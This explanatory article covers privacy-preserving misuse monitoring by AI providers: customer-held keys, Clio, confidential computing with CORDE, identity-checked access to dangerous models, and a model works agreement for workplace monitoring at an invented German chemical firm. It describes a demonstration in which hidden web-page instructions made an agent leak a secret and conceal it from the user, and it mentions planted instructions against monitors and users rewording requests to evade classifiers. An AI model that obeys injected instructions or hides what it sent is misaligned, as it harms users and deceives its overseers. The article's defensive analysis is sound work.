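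OpenAI is developing something close to this for businesses. It would store a customer's content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls, so OpenAI's staff could read the content only if the customer chose to share it. Help Net Security reports that customers can also choose to manage their own keys under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer running the harmful project itself would be a poor second party, because it could refuse to share the content. Private users have no business customer to hold the key for them, so an independent organisation would have to hold it.

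Codes are not enough without encryption, because people identify themselves in what they write. Agyemang and colleagues tested ways of removing sensitive details from invented prompts. Software that recognises names failed to fully remove 15% of the marked details in prompts full of names and addresses. When the only clue was a description, such as a finance chief married to someone at a competitor, it failed to fully remove 95%. Having a local model also rephrase the text reduced this only to 94%.

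Whistledown, a commercial tool, uses the same substitute for a name throughout a conversation, such as "Lily" for "Mary", and restores the real name in the reply. This keeps the story coherent for the chatbot, but a colleague who read the altered text could probably still guess who Mary was.

Requiring both the provider and a second body to unlock a log works well for reconstructing an attack, provided someone at the second body is available at night and at weekends. The provider can close an account without waiting for that person. A court could still order both parties to unlock a log, so the rule protects users more against curious or careless staff than against the state.

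It also doesn't explain how the automated search works. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article written soon after both companies announced their new systems, pointed out that software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored, and that neither company had explained how this would happen. A provider that can change that software without anyone noticing can also use it to copy any of the text.

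### Classifiers inside a sealed environment

Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem by running software in a "trusted execution environment", a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Before sending a prompt, the user's device checks what software is running inside, a process called remote attestation. The chip returns a signed digital fingerprint of the software, and the device compares it with the fingerprint it expects. If the two match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the trusted environment can read it.

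The model then answers inside the environment, where software can also classify the exchange. The provider's staff receive only what the software is designed to release, such as an alert with a category and a severity, and do not see the prompt or the reply.

Companies can already run language models this way. Microsoft's Azure cloud offers one such service, and according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), outsiders can check which versions of the model and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published a joint paper on how the approach could work for AI models. *Conditional Recall* (2025) gives a slowdown of no more than 7% on a recent generation of Nvidia chips. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Agyemang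 and colleagues put it at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal for models much smaller than today's chatbots.

A sealed environment protects users only if they know what comes out of it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Its system, CORDE, keeps everything derived from a user's data inside by default. Before releasing anything, CORDE must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. A second sealed environment keeps this log, and the user's device checks that both environments are using the same log. Otherwise the provider could record its disclosures in one log and show the user another. In a test with an AI agent that made many requests to outside services, the recording added about 0.5% to the time each task took.

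In a demonstration of CORDE, a user asked an agent that had been told a secret for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained hidden instructions to send the secret to an outside address. The agent sent it and told the user only the opening hours. CORDE didn't prevent the leak, but the log recorded it. A second agent then examined the saved messages inside the sealed environment and gave the provider a report that explained the cause without repeating the secret.

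A provider could investigate misuse in a similar way, with an agent that reads weeks of an account's encrypted history and reports only which organisations need a warning. But the agent can make mistakes, and attackers could plant instructions for it, as CLIOPATRA did for Clio's models. For a serious accusation, a person would still need to see the relevant passages.

CORDE's openness also makes misuse harder to monitor. If a classifier reports someone for planning an attack, that person can read the report, learn which request triggered it, and word the next one differently. The provider can't delay showing the entry, because Shiina and colleagues guarantee that users who ask for their records get all of them. As a compromise, an independent auditor could see safety alerts immediately and the user could see them some weeks later, but the user would have to trust the auditor in the meantime.

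CORDE also doesn't combine data from different users, so it couldn't find a network of accounts that each do a small part of the misuse. A provider could add that function, but the sealed software would then compare all users' conversations with one another, and it would be harder to decide whose log should record the result.

Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to inspect the software, because the fingerprint proves only which program is running, not whether that program releases more than it should. Whenever the provider improves its classifier, the fingerprint changes and someone has to inspect the new version. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties. Publishing the classifier would make inspection easier but would also help attackers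 practise against it, so confidential review by an outside auditor seems more realistic.

### Checking who gets dangerous capabilities

Besides analysing conversations, as all these designs do, a provider can give dangerous capabilities only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic does this with its strongest models. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cyber security, while Mythos is the same model for approved organisations. According to Forrester, the first users of Mythos 5 were the US government, partners in a programme called Glasswing, and approved biology researchers.

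Applicants for access typically have to show who they are, where they work and why they need the model. The provider can then monitor this small group more closely, as Anthropic does by excluding Mythos from its temporary zero-retention offer. If 20,000 approved users each had ten conversations a day, the provider would store 200,000 conversations a day by keeping them all, compared with 100 million for the whole public in the earlier example.

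Giving virologists separate access can give everyone else more privacy. A provider that serves both virologists and the general public with one model must let many borderline questions through and then look for signs of bad intent. If virologists have their own access, the public model can refuse those questions and the provider can discard them. A student whose question is refused doesn't get an answer, but the provider doesn't start a file on the student for asking.

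People can get around these checks too, by using stolen keys or dishonest resellers, and an approved scientist can turn out to be dangerous. So the provider still needs to monitor what approved users do.

The checks also exclude people who have a good reason to use the model but can't prove it, such as some researchers at small institutes or in countries the provider distrusts. They also leave the provider with a list of people who work on pathogens or security flaws, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The provider should delete the passport scans and research plans used in each check sooner than it deletes the result.

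The table below treats each design separately, although a provider can combine several of them. It includes ordinary 30-day logs for comparison.

| Design | Who can see ordinary conversations | Detection while the model answers | Detection across time | Reconstruction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text kept for 30 days | Software, and staff after a flag; courts can demand them | Yes | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, within 30 days |
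| Clio, research version | Software; analysts see only summaries, which can leak details | No | Large patterns only | No |
| Clio, safety version | Software, and a few authorised staff | No | Good for networks, poor for one person | Yes, while the text exists |
| Differentially private summaries | Software; readers see only summaries with noise | No | Large patterns only | No |
| Flagged conversations only | Nobody, unless a classifier flags them by mistake | Yes | Partly | Mostly from the first flag onwards |
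| Scores only | Nobody, but the scores hint at the subject | Yes | Yes, with many mistakes | No |
| Two-party unlocking | Software, and people only if both parties agree | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some delay |
| Confidential computing | Only software in the sealed environment | Yes | Yes for one account, harder across accounts | Partly, through reports from inside |
| Identity checks | Depends on the logs; approved users give up more privacy | Yes, with stricter refusals for the public | Only if the provider keeps logs of approved users | Only if the provider keeps logs of approved users |

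## What would a lawful monitoring scheme at work look like?

An employer could probably justify searching company AI accounts for a short list of very serious kinds of misuse if software did most of the searching, nobody learned a user's name without good reason, and managers could not use the results to judge performance. European courts have not yet ruled on such a scheme, so an employer has to base one on the case law on emails and cameras, advice from data protection authorities, and model works agreements.

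The company in this example is invented. It makes chemicals in Germany and has 5,000 employees, a works council and company accounts with an AI provider. Some of its chemists handle substances that could be used as weapons. The provider's software scans employees' prompts, but the text stays in encrypted storage that the company controls, as in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced.

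The company can draw on three published models, all written for workplace AI in general rather than for misuse monitoring. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, by Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues for the German digital industry association Bitkom, sets out what an agreement on AI should cover. *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025) is a template from bayme vbm, which represents Bavarian metal and electrical employers. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (Ranft and Wannöffel, 2026) offers clauses with commentary from HUMAINE, a Bochum research project that worked with three companies. This is the academic model, but its publisher is a joint office of the university in Bochum and the union IG Metall. The union also has its own model, in Grasy's *Künstliche Intelligenz Rahmenvereinbarungen*.

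### Who watches for what

The provider is better placed to recognise catastrophic misuse because it has the classifiers and can compare alerts from many customers. If an intruder uses keys stolen from five companies, each company sees only part of the attack.

An AI provider may find it hard to tell a pesticide chemist from a poisoner. The employer knows who has permission to work with a substance, which project they are on and what they can access in the storeroom. It can also ask them directly.

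In the example, the provider therefore searches for dangerous requests and blocks the answers. The company checks whether the employee has permission for the work, decides whether anyone may read the text, and talks to the employee. It does not run its own weapons classifier, because that would mostly add false alarms.

The company deals with leaks separately. A filter on each laptop warns employees when they are about to paste a customer list into an AI tool, and keeps no record. LfDI Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the German state's data protection commissioner, advises employers to prefer prevention to later checks.

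### Agreeing on what to search for

Before buying anything, the company carries out a data protection impact assessment. It needs to find out which teams the classifier is likely to flag by mistake, whether blocking answers would be enough without keeping a log, and what a manager could learn from an alert. Under the bayme vbm template, the employer gives either the result of the assessment or its reasons for not doing one, and an employer that scans prompts would struggle to justify skipping it.

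Ranft and Wannöffel would involve the works council through an AI commission, made up of two members each from the employer and employee sides and the data protection officer, who oversees the company's compliance with data protection law. The commission would receive documents on each system before the company buys it. It could only make recommendations, so the works council would keep its veto.

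The two sides then agree on a list of misuse that the software may look for:

- help with making, obtaining or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- attacks on the control systems of a plant or on other critical systems
- use of an employee's account by an intruder

Private use, complaints about management and ordinary breaches of company rules are not on the list.

The employers' template is stricter about the purpose of monitoring than the academic model. bayme vbm warns that "to ensure IT security" is too vague, and wants a narrow description that names the data needed. Ranft and Wannöffel allow the use of personal data to keep systems secure and to check compliance with works agreements and the law, but an employer could present almost any search as a compliance check.

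The two employer-side documents differ on the legal ground for monitoring. Gehrmann and colleagues still treat a clear statement of purpose in the works agreement as part of creating a legal ground. bayme vbm no longer recommends this because of the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling on works agreements. It tells employers to rely on one of the GDPR's own grounds instead. The company follows bayme vbm's more cautious advice and relies on legitimate interests.

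A provider's software update could undermine the agreed list by adding monitoring it doesn't include, such as a classifier for hostile language. Under the bayme vbm template, the existing agreement normally covers updates, and a dispute over whether an update needs a new agreement does not stop its provisional rollout. Negotiations do not hold up the provisional introduction of a new system either, although the template mentions alternatives. The company could therefore run the classifier for months while the two sides argued. In the example, any new category stays switched off until the works council agrees.

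Gehrmann and colleagues describe a traffic-light system that could also prevent this. The employer can introduce a "green" system after informing the works council, but a "yellow" one needs approval from a special committee, and a "red" one needs approval from the general works council. The company should class both the monitoring software and any new search category as red.

Works councils often ask for safeguards such as deletion periods and rules on where data are stored, but they may have to bargain for them. In December 2024 the regional labour court in Hesse held that a council's right over monitoring technology does not extend to data protection law, Gehrmann and colleagues report. The council can still refuse its consent to the monitoring and take the dispute to a conciliation board, so the company has a good reason to offer these safeguards.

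### From an alert to an opened conversation

Suppose the employees have four conversations each on a working day, or 20,000 in total. If the provider's first check wrongly flags 0.1% of them and the second check keeps a tenth of these mistakes, two harmless conversations a day will still be flagged, or about 40 a month, most of them probably from chemists.

Each remaining flag produces an alert that shows the category, severity and time, with a code in place of the employee's name. This fits the advice of Gehrmann and colleagues that employers should preferably analyse such data either in anonymised or pseudonymised form or for a specific reason.

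A program then compares the alert with a register of who may work with which substances, and for what purpose. If the request fits, the program closes the alert and nobody reads the text. If this step closes three-quarters of the alerts, people have to examine the remaining 10 a month, or 120 a year. Nearly all of these will concern innocent employees, and the company may never find an attacker.

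The register has to list activities as well as substances, because permission to test a pesticide on insects does not cover questions about releasing it in a crowded building. A chemist who asks such questions is potentially more dangerous than a curious clerk, because the chemist has a laboratory.

The bayme vbm model leaves the retention period blank, and Ranft and Wannöffel's allows storage only for as long as the purpose requires. The company keeps the encrypted log for 30 days so that the provider's software can recognise a project spread over several sessions. Employees can keep older chats for their own use, but the software cannot search them. The log is the hardest part of the scheme to defend because it covers everyone, and a company that has no dangerous materials should probably not keep one.

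Staff need to know all this in advance. *Dienstliche und private E-Mail- und Internet-Nutzung am Arbeitsplatz* (2013), guidance from LfDI Baden-Württemberg, another state's data protection commissioner, told employers to decide beforehand how much they would log and how long they would keep the logs, and to announce both.

Nobody can open a conversation alone. The head of security makes a written request, and the data protection officer must approve it. The officer reads the flagged passage first and releases it to security only if it could fall within the agreed list. They look up the employee's name only if the passage still seems dangerous, and need a second joint decision to open the rest of the 30 days. A log records everything they read. bayme vbm recommends giving access rights to job roles rather than named people, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate when someone leaves.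 This also makes it easier to appoint deputies for nights and weekends.

Giving the data protection officer a key risks breaching the GDPR, which bars the officer from taking on tasks that conflict with their supervisory role. The officer should therefore only decide whether a request meets the agreed conditions, and leave the investigation to security. Someone else has to check the officer's decisions.

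The works council learns on the same day that the two have opened a passage, and in which category, but not the employee's name. LfDI Baden-Württemberg similarly recommended involving the staff representatives and the data protection officer when an employer examines its logs more closely because it suspects misuse. Ranft and Wannöffel go further and prohibit checks without the works council. If a council member were present at every opening, the employee would have a witness, but one more colleague would read something private. The company therefore lets the employee decide at the hearing whether a council member may see the text.

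### The hearing and what follows

If the passage still looks dangerous, the company normally holds a hearing within three working days. The employee receives the passage, the names of everyone who has read it and the reason for the alert. They may bring a works council member or a lawyer. A specialist from another department helps judge the chemistry.

The person who decides on an alert needs enough time and authority to reject it. Gehrmann and colleagues cite guidance on automated decisions from Germany's data protection authorities, which says a purely formal human role is not enough. Staff shortages and time pressure do not excuse adopting a machine's result unchecked. German law also requires the company to hear the works council before dismissing the employee.

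If the employee's explanation is convincing, the company deletes the text within a week and tells the provider that the alert was a mistake. It keeps the alert's time, category and outcome, without the employee's name, for the six months that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems. Gehrmann and colleagues expect that AI that checks on employees by searching emails or log files will usually count as high-risk.

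The provider may have its own copy of employees' prompts. bayme vbm advises employers to ensure by contract that the provider does not use prompts for its own purposes, such as improving its filters, or at least that it has a legal ground for doing so and informs people if the purpose changes. Without such a clause, a chemist's flagged question could remain in a classifier's training data long after the employer deleted its own copy.

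Managers cannot see the alerts, and the company may not use them in decisions about appraisals, pay or promotion. The model agreements support such a ban, but their wording is too broad for this scheme. bayme vbm suggests excluding any monitoring of performance and behaviour with the AI system, which, taken literally, would also prohibit searching the logs for weapons-related use. Ranft and Wannöffel bar the employer from using data from AI systems for appraisals, warnings or other measures against employees, so the company could not even warn someone who had tried to make a poison. The company's agreement therefore allows disciplinary action only for the listed types of misuse, and only after a hearing.

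The employer and academic models differ most over what happens if the employer breaks the ban. Ranft and Wannöffel's clauses would require the employer to reverse any personnel measure based on the data and bar it from using the data as evidence. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that such a bar would not bind a court, although a court may exclude the data because of the breach of data protection law itself. Early deletion and restricted access are therefore more reliable than the ban on evidence. According to Covington, a company that later wanted AI to help assess its staff would also need the works council's agreement to the assessment principles.

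### Three cases

A chemist who develops pesticides asks how small changes to a molecule affect its toxicity. The provider's live check blocks the answer because some pesticides resemble nerve agents. The register shows that the chemist has permission for this work, so the program closes the alert. But the chemist still has no answer and may trigger the same alert every week. The company should apply to the provider for verified access for this team, because the chemists may otherwise take their questions elsewhere.

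Suppose an employee in the purchasing department asks an AI system how to produce a toxic gas and release it indoors. The provider blocks the answer, and the register lists no permission for the request. The data protection officer and security read the passage within an hour. If it describes a plan, they look up the employee's name, block the employee's access to the storerooms and call the police. They hold a hearing only once the police agree to it. If the passage is clearly from a crime novel, they close the alert without looking up the name. If they can't tell, they hold a hearing.

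Suppose a production worker asks the chatbot to improve a union leaflet. Nothing on the list covers leaflets, so normally nobody at the company sees the request. But if the leaflet accuses the company of exposing staff to a poisonous solvent, a classifier might flag it, and the worker has no permission to work on poisons. The data protection officer then reads the passage, finds no listed misuse and closes the alert before security sees the text. The company should not try to prevent such alerts with a classifier that recognises union material, because that would sort its staff by union activity.

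LfDI Mecklenburg-Vorpommern says that the communications of staff representatives and people with a duty of confidentiality must in principle be protected from monitoring. The company therefore lets nobody open the accounts of works council members or the company doctor, although the provider still blocks dangerous answers in those accounts. The exemption does not cover the worker with the leaflet, who is a union member without a seat on the council.

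| | Chemist | Purchasing employee | Worker with the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's staff | Category and severity at once | Category and severity at once | Nothing, or a mistaken category and severity |
| Data protection officer | A monthly total | The passage within an hour, then the name if needed | Nothing, or the passage without a name |
| Security | A monthly total | A coded alert at once, then the passage, then the name if needed | Nothing, or a coded alert |
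| Works council | A monthly total | A notice the same day, without a name | Nothing, or a notice the same day, without a name |
| Line manager | Nothing | Only what is needed to keep people safe | Nothing |
| Employee | An automatic notice at once | The blocked answer at once, the passage and the names of its readers at a hearing | Nothing, or a notice that someone read the passage and closed the alert |

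### Does the provider tell the employer?

The scheme works only if the company hears about a flag. The company does hear about it in systems that keep the text with the customer. Under other arrangements, the provider's own reviewers may read the flagged passage and close the account. The company may then learn only that an employee can no longer log in, while that employee still has a key to the laboratory.

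Neither Ranft and Wannöffel's model nor bayme vbm's has a clause on telling the employer about a flag. Ranft and Wannöffel want contracts that require the provider to document updates and regularly analyse risks, while bayme vbm's model covers the provider's use of data for its own purposes.

The company should negotiate an agreement for the AI provider to notify it of misuse alerts, within an hour for the most severe and within one working day for the rest. Each notice would contain the category, severity, time and account code, but no conversation text. It would go to a mailbox that only security and the data protection officer can open, because an ordinary administrator could easily match the code to a name.

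The company also has to tell the provider when a chemist has permission, or the provider may eventually ban the account. Handing over the whole register would give the provider a list of everyone who works with dangerous substances, so the company replies to each alert separately with "authorised" or "not authorised".

The provider should be free to withhold notice only if the company's own managers appear to be involved, because a notice would warn the suspects. It should go to the authorities instead. Police may also ask it to delay a notice about a single employee.

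### Investigating in secret

A hearing within three days gives a guilty employee time to destroy evidence. LfDI Baden-Württemberg recommended telling people when they are under suspicion, and a general power to investigate secretly would remove most of the scheme's protection. But if someone seems to be collecting ingredients for a weapon, the company can't reasonably start by inviting them to a hearing.

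The agreement could therefore let the company postpone the hearing for up to 14 days. Security would have to write down the facts that point to a serious crime and explain why telling the employee would endanger people or evidence. The search would cover one account. Afterwards the company would tell the employee about the search, even if it had found nothing.

The company would keep the investigation secret from the employee but tell the chair of the works council in confidence. If the chair is the suspect, a deputy takes over. This comes closer to Ranft and Wannöffel's rule against checks without the council. When lives may be at risk, the company should hand the case to the police, who can search a home and a private phone, rather than use the 14 days to investigate the case itself.

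### Staff who switch to private accounts

An employee who wants help with a poison can use a private account on their own phone. The provider may still block the answer, but it probably doesn't know where the person works, and the company learns nothing. No workplace monitoring scheme can detect this, so the company also has to lock its storerooms and keep track of its stocks.

bayme vbm takes a strict line on private tools. Its template prohibits the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and requires staff to report unprompted any AI system they use that is not on the approved list. Honest employees will do so, but someone with bad intentions will not, and many others will keep quiet because they would be admitting to a breach of the rules.

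The company can block these services on its own network without recording who tried to reach them. It also has to offer a useful alternative. If the approved chatbot refuses half of the chemists' questions, they will ask all of their questions elsewhere.

Private accounts are suitable for personal matters, such as an email about a diagnosis, but not for company data such as a customer list. Gehrmann and colleagues say that deliberately entering trade secrets into an unsecured public tool may be a serious breach of duty, which can lead to dismissal. But the employer can hold this against an employee only if it has trained them on the specific risks.

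The company could also allow some private use of its own accounts. *Private und dienstliche Internetnutzung*, guidance from Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority (ULD), states that an employer may limit permitted private use and check that staff keep to the limits, preferably under a works agreement. A monthly limit on chatbot messages would be easier to check than a limit on their subject, because nobody would have to read them.

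### Small firms without a works council

A laboratory with 40 employees may have no works council and no data protection officer of its own. Codes will not conceal anyone's identity there, since everybody knows who works on which substance. At the rates assumed above, the two checks would leave only about four false flags a year.

Such a firm can do without a 30-day log. It can rely on the provider's live check and ask an outside data protection officer to examine the few alerts that arrive. The officer would give the owner an employee's name only if the flagged passage pointed to listed misuse.

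A firm without staff representatives still needs written rules, and ULD advises putting them in a form other than a works agreement. Ranft and Wannöffel suggest that management and staff draw up guidelines together using parts of their model, although they have so far tried the model only in companies with a works council. Guidelines are weaker than a works agreement because the owner can usually change them alone. A promise in each employment contract not to use alerts to assess performance would be harder to withdraw.

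### What an outside auditor could test

The company and the works council choose an auditor together, and the company pays. Ranft and Wannöffel would let the works council check compliance at any time, question the system administrators and bring in outside experts at the company's expense. Gehrmann and colleagues warn against regulating these checks too heavily, because the law already gives the council extensive rights of inspection. They accept that the council can in principle see log data, but point out that data minimisation applies to the council too. An auditor who examines the logs and reports only totals and breaches would satisfy both sides.

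The first audit should happen before the scheme goes live. If negotiations stall, Gehrmann and colleagues suggest a temporary agreement in which the works council tolerates the system in return for monitoring and audit rights. Ranft and Wannöffel limit a pilot to three months, extendable once by up to three more. During the pilot, the company could run the scheme entirely on invented conversations.

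The auditor would enter these conversations through test accounts, after warning the provider so that it doesn't ban the accounts. Some conversations would imitate dangerous requests, and others would resemble the pesticide question, the union leaflet or an email about an illness. The auditor could then see which ones caused an alert and who received it.

The auditor also uses invented conversations to test whether the access controls and deletion work. The auditor asks an administrator to try to open one without the data protection officer's approval, and searches the backups and the provider's systems for another after its deletion date. The auditor then compares the storage system's access records with the written approvals. Any access without a matching approval is a breach, even if the person who read the text had good intentions.

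The auditor would find it harder to tell whether managers have used the alerts against people. The auditor could check whether employees whose names the company looked up later received more warnings or worse appraisals than similar colleagues. But the company may look up only a handful of employees a year, so this comparison would reveal only blatant retaliation. Confidential interviews with those employees would probably be more useful.

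The number of test conversations matters as well. If the scheme misses a share p of dangerous requests, the chance that it catches all of n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitoring scheme misses 5% of requests of a given kind, the chance that it catches all 60 in a test is slightly under 5%. An auditor who sees the scheme catch all 60 can therefore be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one in 20 requests of this kind. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100, the auditor would need about 300 test requests. Even then, the result applies only to requests like those the auditor thought of, and an attacker may think of others.
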